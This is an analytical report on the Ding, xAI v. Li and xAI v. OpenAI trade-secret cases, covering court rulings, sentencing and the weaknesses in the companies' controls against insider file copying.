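In February, Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to acquit him on all counts or order a new trial. In June, the judge rejected a separate claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*. Two weeks later, on 29 June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial on the theft counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), the judge wrote that prosecutors had offered "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", Ding's Chinese start-up, when he uploaded the files.

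Chhabria's refusal to acquit Ding adds little to the verdict on Google's measures, because a judge deciding that request must read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. His refusal to order a new trial is slightly more informative, because on that request a judge may weigh the evidence and the witnesses himself, although he should overturn a jury only in exceptional cases. If Chhabria had thought it plainly wrong to call Google's protection reasonable, he could have ordered a new trial. But the passage that MLex quotes is about Ding's intent and doesn't endorse Google's access rules or labels.

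### Why the espionage convictions fell

Chhabria left economic espionage for a later order. He had already interpreted that crime fairly broadly before the trial, when Ding asked him to dismiss the charges. Courthouse News reports that he ruled a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The remaining question was whether Ding intended or knew, when he took the secrets, that the Chinese government or a body it controlled would benefit.

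Prosecutors had plenty of evidence about Ding's dealings with the Chinese state, but nearly all of it dated from the autumn of 2023. In early November he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in his start-up if MiraclePlus took part. He met officials of a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. Around early December he applied to a Shanghai talent programme and wrote that he planned to help China develop "world class compute infrastructure capability". By then, at least six months had passed since the last upload prosecutors had charged.

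They tried to close this gap in two ways. First, Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued that because Ding later carried out the plan, a reasonable jury could find that he had conceived it as early as May 2022. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called a similar inference "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

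The second was to treat Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 as another theft, committed when his interest in working with state bodies was well documented. Chhabria doubted that moving files he had already stolen to a different device could be theft again. He also told prosecutors at a second hearing in June that they had never presented that theory to the jury. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences, Courthouse News reported.

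On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. In his view, Ding had by late 2023 merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

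The ruling matters for judging Google's security mainly because it changes the kind of adversary the evidence points to. On the evidence that survived, an engineer who wanted to run his own company took these files over the course of a year, without proven help or direction from a foreign state. That makes the case weaker evidence of Chinese espionage, but it also makes Google's failure to notice somewhat more worrying, since a foreign intelligence service would presumably be better at hiding its work.

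In the August order, Chhabria said the evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He may have been referring first to Ding's clumsy attempts to use the material and then to the months of copying.

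### The sentence and the missing loss figure

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, and NDTV Profit, both relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reported a fine of $25,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500, so one figure probably has a misplaced zero.

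Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that his career in technology was over and that his start-up was defunct. Chhabria replied that a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow". He also thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was, so he went above it. He may have deliberately stopped a day short of a year because Ding is a permanent resident, not a citizen, and a theft sentence of a year or more makes deportation much harder to avoid.

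A range of zero to six months seems low, given that prosecutors had told the jury about a decade of work and millions of dollars. Mint and NDTV Profit do not explain the range or say how the court valued the loss, but the federal sentencing guidelines allow a rough inference. Theft of trade secrets starts at 6 points, and a larger loss adds more. A first offender falls in the range of zero to six months only with 8 points or fewer. A loss of $1 million would have added 14 points and put Ding's range above two years, even after the reduction that many first offenders get. The court therefore almost certainly put the loss at no more than some tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly at nothing.

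That result is defensible because Google still had its files and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anybody. The guidelines allow a judge to measure loss by the cost of developing a trade secret, but Chhabria evidently did not use a figure close to Google's full development cost. His valuation for sentencing does not undermine the jury's finding, because a secret can be valuable to its owner even when a thief fails to exploit it.

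The restitution must be for something else, because counting $189,000 as the loss would alone have added 10 points. The money most likely repays expenses Google incurred while helping with the federal investigation and prosecution. Courts can order restitution for such costs, but the guidelines exclude them from the loss. If the money does repay those expenses, the amount doesn't measure what the chip documents were worth, and it wouldn't include everything Google spent on its own investigation.

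### The appeals and the October sanctions

Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction for theft, MLex reported on 19 October. In the government's appeal, the Ninth Circuit will decide for itself whether any rational jury could have found the necessary intent. If it decides that one could have, it can restore the verdicts without another trial. Ding's appeal could add more to what the public knows about Google. If he argues again that Google's measures were unreasonable, both sides will have to quote the testimony about access and labels in their briefs, and the judges may have to decide whether opening a document to 160,000 people is compatible with keeping it secret.

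On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on businesses connected to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions may include freezing their assets in the United States and restricting their banking, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and said it would take unspecified "necessary measures".

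The Straits Times says the department used a law from early 2023 against the theft of US trade secrets. This is almost certainly the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the department's first use of the act, that February, against a Russian national and two companies. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding's uploads in 2022 were too early to count, so the finding must be based on his 2023 uploads or the December download.

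No court has tested that finding, and the trial evidence supports it only in part. The jury accepted that Ding stole the secrets to benefit himself or his start-up, but prosecutors did not show that he used them there. Zhisuan did not formally exist until October 2023, five months after the last charged upload. MiraclePlus denies that it invested in the company. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus a 7 percent stake. Both accounts could be true only if MiraclePlus never paid for the stake.

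## xAI v. Li: a departing engineer and a log review

The best evidence about Google's controls came from its own security staff, who answered questions under oath. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the main public source is an unsworn document by its lawyers. On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in federal court in San Francisco. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential files and trade secrets days before he resigned to join OpenAI. (Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July, KQED (2026) reported.)

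### The security programme xAI claims

xAI lists its protections in one long sentence and calls them "industry standard—and industry leading—practices". All employees get regular security training, and those who handle sensitive data take a further course with a test. The company runs background checks on employees and contractors who may access its data. It has a security team and a written policy, and it encrypts and updates employees' devices. It also names two outside standards, NIST 800-171 Rev. 3 and SOC 2 Type II.

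NIST 800-171 is a set of roughly a hundred requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 3 came out in 2024. Several of the requirements apply directly to a case like Li's. Under them, companies should give people only the access their jobs need, control where information can flow, keep and review logs, and end employees' access when they leave. But the standard leaves many details open, including how often companies must review the logs, so a company that read them once a month might comply. A company could also follow the standard closely and still let an engineer copy files he had permission to open. NIST publishes a separate, stricter set of requirements for information that the most capable attackers are likely to want, and xAI doesn't mention it.

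xAI's wording here is also modest. It adopted the standard "as a baseline for internal security standards", which is weaker than meeting every requirement, and it does not claim that an outside assessor checked.

For a SOC 2 report, a kind of report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an outside accounting firm examines how a company protects the data it handles for customers. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. The auditor mostly tests the controls the company has chosen. If one of those controls is a monthly review of transfer logs, the auditor checks that the reviews took place. A clean report therefore doesn't mean that the company blocks uploads to private accounts. xAI doesn't say which systems its report covered,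 and a report about the service for paying customers might leave out the computers engineers use to train models.

The remaining measures mostly address other threats. Disk encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop, but Li was logged in to his own work laptop, which decrypted files for him as it should. Updates fix vulnerabilities that intruders use, but Li didn't need one to get in. Training and confidentiality agreements tell employees what they may not do, which deters some people. Nothing on the list would reliably have stopped an authorised user from copying files.

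That is odd, because xAI did have relevant software. The complaint mentions "security software designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration" only later, when it describes how the company found the copying. xAI listed more controls in October 2025, when it amended its complaint in a separate suit against OpenAI. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI said that it restricted the code of its Grok model to a small group of engineers and executives, limited permissions for outside transfers, and monitored unusual downloads. If all of this was in place in July 2025, Li must have been in the small group, and either his permissions let him send files out or he found a way around the limits.

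### From the copying to the lawsuit

Li joined xAI in February 2024, when it had about 20 engineers, and helped develop and train Grok. In the summer of 2025 the company arranged two sales of his shares, for about $7 million in total. It agreed to the second, for $2.2 million, partly because it wanted to keep him.

The money from that sale arrived on Friday 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on Monday 28 July. On Friday 1 August, his last day, he signed a termination certificate declaring that he had searched for all company documents and returned them.

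xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August in a "routine review of logs", 17 days after it happened. It emailed Li a demand letter that same day, asking for the data and for access to his personal storage. According to xAI, he then changed the password of the account that held the uploaded files.

Li met xAI at its law firm's offices on 14 and 15 August, and brought a criminal defence lawyer. xAI alleges that he admitted, aloud and in a handwritten statement, to deliberately taking files and covering his tracks. For part of the following weekend he let the company hold two of his laptops and his phone, but not examine their contents. On 18 August he signed an authorisation for forensic experts to copy his devices and accounts.

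Li was supposed to provide all his passwords. xAI says the password for the most important account was missing. According to the company, Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember it, although he had changed it only a week before. xAI also says it found other accounts that Li had not disclosed, some containing xAI material. It had still not received the password when it sued ten days later.

Sending the demand letter may have been a mistake, because xAI says Li locked the company out of his storage the day he received it. A civil seizure would have given him no warning, but seizures are hard to get, and a letter is the usual first step. The letter also led, within three days, to the meeting where Li allegedly made his admission.

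xAI alleges that Li accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned on 28 July, which OpenAI disputes. According to Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI said in its answer to the later suit that it made the offer on 28 July and that Li accepted by 1 August. By OpenAI's dates, Li copied the files three days before he had a formal offer, though he was presumably already in talks. OpenAI later withdrew the offer.

### Access, monitoring and the exit

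The complaint is most informative about three weaknesses that xAI had no obvious wish to publicize. The table separates the company's allegations from reasonable inferences.

| Subject | Allegation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Li had access to components across xAI's whole technology stack. | xAI had not much reduced an early engineer's access as the company grew. |
| Monitoring | xAI found the copying in the logs of its security software on 11 August. | The software recorded the transfer without stopping it, and nobody acted on any alert before then. |
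| Departure | xAI relied on Li's certificate and did not investigate him further when he left. | Nobody checked his recent transfers before his last day, or a check missed them. |

A technology stack is all the software a product depends on, from the programs that run the data centres to the code that trains the model and the app customers open. xAI alleges that Li had access to, and responsibility for, "components across the entirety" of its stack, which is not quite the same as access to everything. In the next paragraph, it calls his access "restricted and controlled". The first description helps xAI show how much harm Li could do, and the second helps it show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Both could be true if xAI set each employee's permissions individually and Li's were very wide. Such wide permissions are normal at a start-up with 20 engineers, but they become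 a risk if nobody reviews them later. xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets but doesn't say whether Li could reach them or took any.

Li's alleged efforts to hide the copying might explain part of the delay. Renaming a file defeats a rule that searches for revealing names, and some monitoring software can't inspect compressed files. Deleting logs from the laptop would not have removed any records that the security software had already sent to a central server, which is probably why xAI could still find the transfer. But the record was apparently clear enough for the company to send a demand letter the same day somebody reviewed it. The delay seems to have come mainly from the time the logs went unread, and less from any difficulty in interpreting them.

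It is also unclear how often xAI carried out its "routine" log reviews. If they were weekly, its staff should have had at least one earlier chance to notice the transfer. If they were monthly, an engineer could resign and leave between two reviews, as Li did. The word "routine" reflects well on xAI because it implies that the company's own process found the theft. If it is accurate, xAI did better than Google, which found Ding's earlier uploads only after an outside tip.

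xAI had a particular reason to be frank about the certificate. It sued Li for fraud as well as misappropriation, and a fraud claim requires proof that the victim relied on the lie. Its lawyers therefore wrote that Li had induced the company to let him leave "without any further investigation into his conduct". For the trade-secret claim, xAI needed to look careful, but for the fraud claim it needed to look trusting. This makes the passage more credible than ordinary self-praise, although the lawyers may have left out some checks that the company did make.

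Searching the logs for an engineer's recent transfers when he resigns is a fairly simple check, and it would probably have worked in Li's case. The security team would have had to look back only to the previous working day, and it had until Friday to do so. Li's contract also let xAI inspect his personal systems to confirm that he had returned or deleted its information, but nothing in the complaint suggests that the company asked to do this before 11 August. Google had made much the same mistake with Ding when it closed an investigation after he signed an affidavit.

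### What Li took and what he admitted

Musk said publicly that Li had taken xAI's "entire codebase", but that claim is not in the complaint. There, xAI describes the stolen trade secrets as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT", which could be almost anything, and gives no number of files. xAI adds that more was "almost certainly" in Li's storage and that it was still investigating. Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate, but "almost certainly" suggests that xAI did not fully know what he had, which would make sense if it couldn't open the main account.

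Musk's version soon reached the court. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) used the phrase "entire code base" for the accusation when it reported on the first hearing, on 2 September. xAI later made the claim formally in its suit against OpenAI. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who has handled both cases, referred to Li's upload of "the entire xAI source code base to a personal cloud account". But Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she was only repeating xAI's allegation, and no judge or jury has found that Li took all the code.

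The claim is plausible in terms of file size. Source code is text, and even millions of lines would probably compress into a file small enough to upload in minutes. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which makes them harder to move unnoticed. Someone with all of xAI's code could learn a great deal about how the company trains Grok, but would still need the weights to run Grok itself.

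xAI says the facts are "beyond dispute" because Li admitted them. A handwritten admission, made with a criminal defence lawyer in the room, would be strong evidence. However, xAI describes the admission in two ways. In one passage Li admitted that he "misappropriated" confidential information and trade secrets, which is a legal conclusion. In another he admitted that he took files, deleted system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. An engineer seems more likely to have written the second. xAI doesn't quote the statement, and the two exhibits it cites are his employment agreement and the termination certificate. It is therefore unclear whether Li said anything about what was in the files, or whether he agreed that they were trade secrets.

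Li's lawyers may also try to keep the statement from a jury. xAI itself calls the August meetings "negotiations", and federal evidence rules generally bar parties from using what someone said in settlement talks to prove the disputed claim. xAI could reply that Li was responding to an investigation and that the parties had nothing to settle yet.

News coverage doesn't always make clear who reported Li's admission. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) attributed the account of it to xAI. Six months later, Belanger wrote simply that two former employees had "admitted to stealing confidential information". In Li's case, the public basis for that statement seems to be xAI's account of the meetings.

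### The restraining order

On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which limits what a defendant can do until the judge can consider a longer-lasting injunction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) is a proposed order that she signed with changes. Within three business days, Li had to:

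- surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's confidential information;
- provide every password, and help xAI to reset any that he had forgotten;
- identify in writing every place where he had stored such information;
- return any paper copies.

xAI requested the term about forgotten passwords, presumably with the missing password in mind. Lin did narrow some of the company's requests. She let Li buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing to them from the old ones. She also limited the search to devices and accounts he had created or used since he started at xAI.

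The order also barred Li from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that it had deleted all its information. Lin set no deadline for that confirmation, though the order would expire on 7 October unless she or the parties extended it. Civil discovery usually takes months, but Li had seven days to answer written questions under oath and hand over documents, and ten days to sit for a deposition.

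Lin wrote that the evidence established "the elements necessary" for a restraining order, and gave her reasons at the hearing. Beck Reed Riden reads this as a finding that xAI was likely to win. That may be right, but federal judges in California can also grant such orders when a case raises serious questions and the plaintiff could suffer much more harm than the defendant. Bloomberg Law reported that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that there would be an order. The order is therefore weak evidence that xAI's security measures were reasonable, since nobody seems to have contested the point.

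### The FBI investigation and Li's right to silence

According to Li's court filings, as described by Beck Reed Riden, the FBI searched his home, car, hotel room and person on 27 August, the day before xAI sued. Agents took three phones, several computers, notebooks, bank receipts and a flash drive. Li was also formally told that he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. xAI does not mention the FBI in its complaint, but it had very likely gone to the bureau, because it had the logs and agents needed enough evidence for search warrants within 16 days of the log review.

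The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give testimony that could incriminate them, even in a civil case. It doesn't usually protect the contents of files that a person created voluntarily. But it can protect the act of handing them over, because that may amount to admitting that the files exist and that the person controls them. The written statement of storage locations was a problem for Li because an honest answer might list the places where he had put xAI's files. His lawyers argued that xAI had designed its requests to give prosecutors a "link in the chain". They also worried that Li could not comply with parts of the order without devices he no longer had.

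In the restraining order, Lin had given Li one day to identify the parts he would refuse to obey on Fifth Amendment grounds. She added that the bans on using xAI's information and working for competitors did not appear to raise the issue. On 9 September she ruled that Li had to attend a deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but that he could invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties immediately.

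The ruling protects Li, but it may leave the public with less information about xAI's security. He presumably knows better than anyone whether the software warned him, whether it blocked his first attempt, and why he thought renaming the files would help. If he declines to answer, a civil jury, unlike a criminal one, can hold his silence against him. That could help xAI win, but it wouldn't explain how the files got past its software.

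### Li's position and the state of the case

Li did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment on the suit. In the arguments Beck Reed Riden describes, Li's lawyers contest xAI's power to make him answer questions but do not offer a different account of what happened on 25 July. This is not an admission, because a competent lawyer would tell even an innocent client to keep quiet during an FBI investigation.

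Lin scheduled a hearing on the longer-lasting injunction for 2 December 2025, so the parties presumably extended the restraining order past its October expiry. Later coverage by Beck Reed Riden and Belanger does not mention the hearing's outcome, but in February 2026 Belanger described xAI's suit against Li as ongoing. The same month, in xAI's case against OpenAI, Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). This is mildly encouraging for xAI, but Li was not a party to that case. Neither the remark nor Lin's final dismissal of the claims against OpenAI in June 2026, reported in South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), resolves the claims against him.

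Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Li. If they charge him and the case goes to trial, his lawyers could ask xAI's security staff how often they read the logs.

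## xAI v. OpenAI: a suit against the hiring company that ended before discovery

On 24 September 2025, less than four weeks after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI in the same court. It said it had found a wider campaign against it while investigating him, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). The second suit was harder to win because xAI had to show that OpenAI acquired or used its secrets, or got somebody to steal them, whereas in the first it had to show that Li took them. Most of xAI's evidence was about what its own employees had done. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case twice, the second time for good.

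### The eight employees

xAI said OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain confidential information, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. Only seven of the eight ended up at OpenAI, because it withdrew its offer to Li. The accusations against them vary a great deal, and for five of the eight there is hardly any accusation at all.

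The new claims about Li concerned his contacts with OpenAI. xAI alleged that he gave an interview presentation containing confidential information on 13 July 2025. On 24 July, a recruiter allegedly told him over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she had sent him a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. The next day he allegedly uploaded xAI's source code, though to a personal account. xAI made several of these claims "on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party thinks likely but doesn't know first-hand. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) denied that the presentation took place. It said the link led to a folder of pay and benefits documents where Li could not upload anything, and it reproduced the recruiter's emails.

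Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, is the only one of the eight who both joined OpenAI and was accused by xAI of copying files. OpenAI says it made him an offer on 29 July and he accepted by 30 July. xAI alleged that on 31 July he used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing tool, to copy source code and other confidential material from his work laptop to a personal device. According to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), which cites the complaint paragraph by paragraph, xAI also alleged that he was not forthcoming about what he had downloaded. xAI believed he kept the code for at least a few weeks, then deleted it during his garden leave, when he was still on xAI's payroll but no longer working. He started at OpenAI on 2 September. xAI did not sue Fraiture in this case, so he had no occasion to give his account in court.

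The third person is a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. He worked at xAI for three months and later took what xAI called a "data center-focused position" at OpenAI. xAI said he had described its data centre operations as its "secret sauce". OpenAI pointed out that the quotation in the complaint was about the data centre *team*, which nobody can own as a trade secret. The original complaint did not allege that he downloaded anything. OpenAI said he first contacted it several weeks after leaving xAI, and that he had left because he refused to take part in unlawful activity there. He made that accusation in an arbitration demand, so the public may never learn whether it was true.

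xAI named the other five, who had worked with its confidential information. OpenAI admitted hiring them and asked Lin to strike the paragraphs about them, since xAI did not accuse them of taking anything. It also argued that people were leaving xAI for many places. In the previous few months the company had lost its general counsel, another senior lawyer, a founder who led its engineering teams and the chief executive of its subsidiary X, and none of them had joined OpenAI.

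### AirDrop, personal phones and an unsigned certificate

Fraiture allegedly took files from xAI by AirDrop, which is harder to monitor than the method Li allegedly used. AirDrop sends a file directly from one device to another without using the company's network or a cloud service, so software that inspects network traffic would miss it. Software on the laptop can record such transfers, and a company that manages its employees' Macs can switch AirDrop off. If the allegation is true, either xAI had not switched it off on this laptop or Fraiture got around the setting.

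Fraiture allegedly copied the files on 31 July, three days after Li resigned and 11 days before xAI's staff read the logs that revealed Li's transfers. If they had checked those transfers when Li gave notice, they might have been watching other engineers by the time Fraiture copied the files. xAI did not publicly say when it discovered Fraiture's copying. If it did so through the Li investigation, detection took at least 11 days and at most 55, when xAI sued.

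OpenAI also alleged that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on personal devices for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to former employees who had tried to leave the channels. If so, confidential messages were on phones that xAI could neither search nor wipe. This is an unsworn claim by an opponent, but OpenAI was in a good position to know because it employed several former xAI staff. OpenAI answered most of the paragraphs xAI wrote about its own affairs by saying it lacked the knowledge to admit or deny them. But it flatly denied the paragraph that called xAI's security industry standard, and it singled out employees' phones.

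xAI amended its complaint in October 2025, two weeks after OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss it. Beck Reed Riden describes a longer list of protections in the new version, including multi-factor login for cloud storage and a termination certificate that departing employees had to sign. The certificate doesn't look like much of a safeguard in these cases. Li allegedly signed a false one. The finance executive refused to sign and, according to OpenAI's summary of the complaint, used profane language in doing so. A refusal at least gives a security team a reason to review what someone has downloaded, but there is no sign that xAI did this or what it would have found.

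The law firm's summary needs some caution. According to it, xAI alleged that Li opened his accounts from OpenAI's network and that OpenAI learned of this during his "onboarding", which is hard to reconcile with his never having worked there. The summary also says xAI accused OpenAI of building stolen methods into its training systems, but the firm later wrote, in an article on Lin's ruling, that xAI made no such allegation. Perhaps xAI asserted these things without supporting facts, in which case a judge could disregard them. The list of protections is probably a fair guide to what xAI claimed, but no one has tested it.

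### The first dismissal: what OpenAI did

On 30 January 2026, four days before a hearing, Lin told the parties that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). She granted it in full on 24 February, in a 15-page order. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by Brittain in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*.

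Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether Li or Fraiture had stolen anything, or whether OpenAI was innocent. Beck Reed Riden explains how she dealt with each argument for holding OpenAI responsible.

xAI's main theory was inducement, meaning that OpenAI had encouraged or directed the thefts. It pointed out that several employees had left at around the same time, that they had dealt with the same recruiter over Signal, and that Li and Fraiture had copied files while they were negotiating with OpenAI. Lin found this insufficient. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, put them into its systems or made either man's job depend on handing them over. OpenAI had argued that the facts had a more ordinary explanation, because recruiters talk to candidates and AI engineers are expensive. It also noted that xAI itself had offered Li and Fraiture millions of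 dollars.

xAI also argued that OpenAI was liable for its employees' acts, as employers often are for what staff do in the course of their work. That failed for Li because he never became an employee. It was xAI's own restraining order that had barred him from starting, after which OpenAI withdrew the offer. Beck Reed Riden notes the irony that an early win against the engineer weakened the later claim against the company. xAI was probably still right to seek the order, since keeping Li out of a competitor was worth more than a better argument in court. For Fraiture, xAI had no facts to show that he used its code after 2 September, and its own belief that he had deleted the code by then made use less likely.

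xAI also could not rely on the similarity between its former employees' old and new jobs. In some states, an employer can argue that a former employee who knows its secrets will inevitably use them in a similar job elsewhere. California rejects this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine because it would stop people from changing jobs. OpenAI argued that much of xAI's complaint depended on the doctrine.

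A hiring company may have to say little at this stage, as a case OpenAI cited shows. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, decided in 2023, an employee had allegedly downloaded thousands of files and erased the evidence before joining a competitor. The competitor said the files weren't on its systems but would not confirm that it had screened or investigated him. The court still dismissed the claim against the competitor, OpenAI wrote. But in July 2025 Lin had let a similar claim go ahead in a suit by the logistics company Flexport, which alleged that its former employee still had the secrets and that his new company had quickly launched a product with similar functions.

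### The second dismissal: asking about past work

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, and OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused the pause on 9 March, saying that xAI should have investigated the facts before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

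The complaint xAI filed later that month focused on Li's interviews. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to know about Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, because OpenAI's own update "could not compete" on complex reasoning. xAI also said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good results, which Li knew well. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), the case depended on a presentation Li gave during recruitment. OpenAI had denied in October that he gave one on 13 July, but Lin had to assume that xAI's version was true.

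Even so, on 15 June Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars xAI from bringing the same claims again. She thought another amendment would be "futile". She found that xAI had described "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects and working out where Li would fit best. Treating those questions as inducement, she wrote, would "potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. A company that receives a secret second-hand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the person disclosing it had no right to do so.

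The ruling seems right about hiring. Engineers can hardly get a job without describing their past work, and a contrary rule would make it risky to hire anyone from a competitor. But an interviewer who asks a specialist how his last team solved a hard problem may get a trade secret in reply, with no file transfer to log. After this decision, the former employer will need evidence that the interviewer wanted confidential details or recognised them, and the hiring company usually holds that evidence.

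No coverage of the case reports an appeal. A losing party in a federal civil case normally has 30 days from the judgment to appeal, so the suit against OpenAI is very likely over. The suit against Li was still active in June, and The Next Web reported that he has denied wrongdoing.

### What OpenAI never had to explain

No report of the case mentions an exchange of documents or a deposition, and xAI's request for six more months suggests that it had obtained little or nothing from OpenAI. In September 2025, Lin had also let xAI seek evidence from third parties in the Li case, and OpenAI would have been an obvious one to ask. If xAI did, the results have not become public.

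The public record therefore has much more detail about xAI's losses than about OpenAI's safeguards against incoming secrets. xAI alleged that one engineer uploaded its code and another sent files to a personal device within a week. OpenAI described its safeguards in one sentence of an unsworn filing written by lawyers. It said that it tells employees it does not want other companies' confidential information, and that it requires new employees to agree not to bring any or use it in their work. Like xAI's termination certificate, this safeguard depends on the honesty of the person who signs.

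An OpenAI security manager could have answered more useful questions under oath. Did anyone ask Fraiture about the files before he started, or check his early code contributions after xAI sued? Can a new engineer connect a personal laptop or a private code repository to OpenAI's systems? Do interviewers have instructions for when a candidate starts to reveal too much? OpenAI may have good answers to all of these. The only technical control it described, in rebutting a specific accusation, was that the recruiting folder did not let Li upload or download files.

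OpenAI said that before the suit its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI which information was missing so that they could look for it, and that xAI did not reply. Musk wrote on X that xAI had sent "many warning letters", according to Courthouse News Service's *Elon Musk's xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025). Both could be true if the letters gave no details. xAI had a reason to be vague, since a precise description would show a competitor which information was valuable. A partial solution is to send hashes, short codes computed from each file, which would let OpenAI search for exact copies without seeing the contents. Hashes would not match code that somebody had edited or rewritten.

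### Why use is hard to prove

If Lin had let the case continue, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets reached OpenAI and, for most of the damage it claimed, that OpenAI used them. In older industries, outsiders can often see signs that a company used a secret. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of Autodesk, a design software company, which persuaded a judge to let its case proceed because a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as its own. Stolen training code rarely leaves such a trace. The code adjusts a model's weights during training, but the finished weights do not contain a copy of it. A better training method might raise the model's test scores, but so might the competitor's own research, and AI companies release better models all the time.

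The law firm calls this a "black box" problem and quotes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, admitting that nobody fully understands how these models work. They are right, but xAI wouldn't need to explain how ChatGPT reasons to show that an engineer had pasted xAI's code into OpenAI's training software. It would need the records of how OpenAI built the model, which people can read. The table shows which records would matter most.

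| What someone takes | Trace in the finished product | Records that could show use |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Usually none | The history of the code repository, showing who added each piece, when and from which account |
| A training method or its settings | Perhaps better results, which independent research could also explain | Settings and logs of training runs before and after the person was hired, design documents, and messages between engineers |
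| Training data | Sometimes, if the model repeats unusual passages | Lists of the data in each training run and where it came from |
| Data centre plans | Perhaps faster construction | Building plans, orders to suppliers and emails |

Experts would have to compare these records with xAI's own, because similar code at both companies might come from the same published paper or open-source library. Both companies would want a protective order limiting the comparison to outside lawyers and experts, so the public would probably see little of it.

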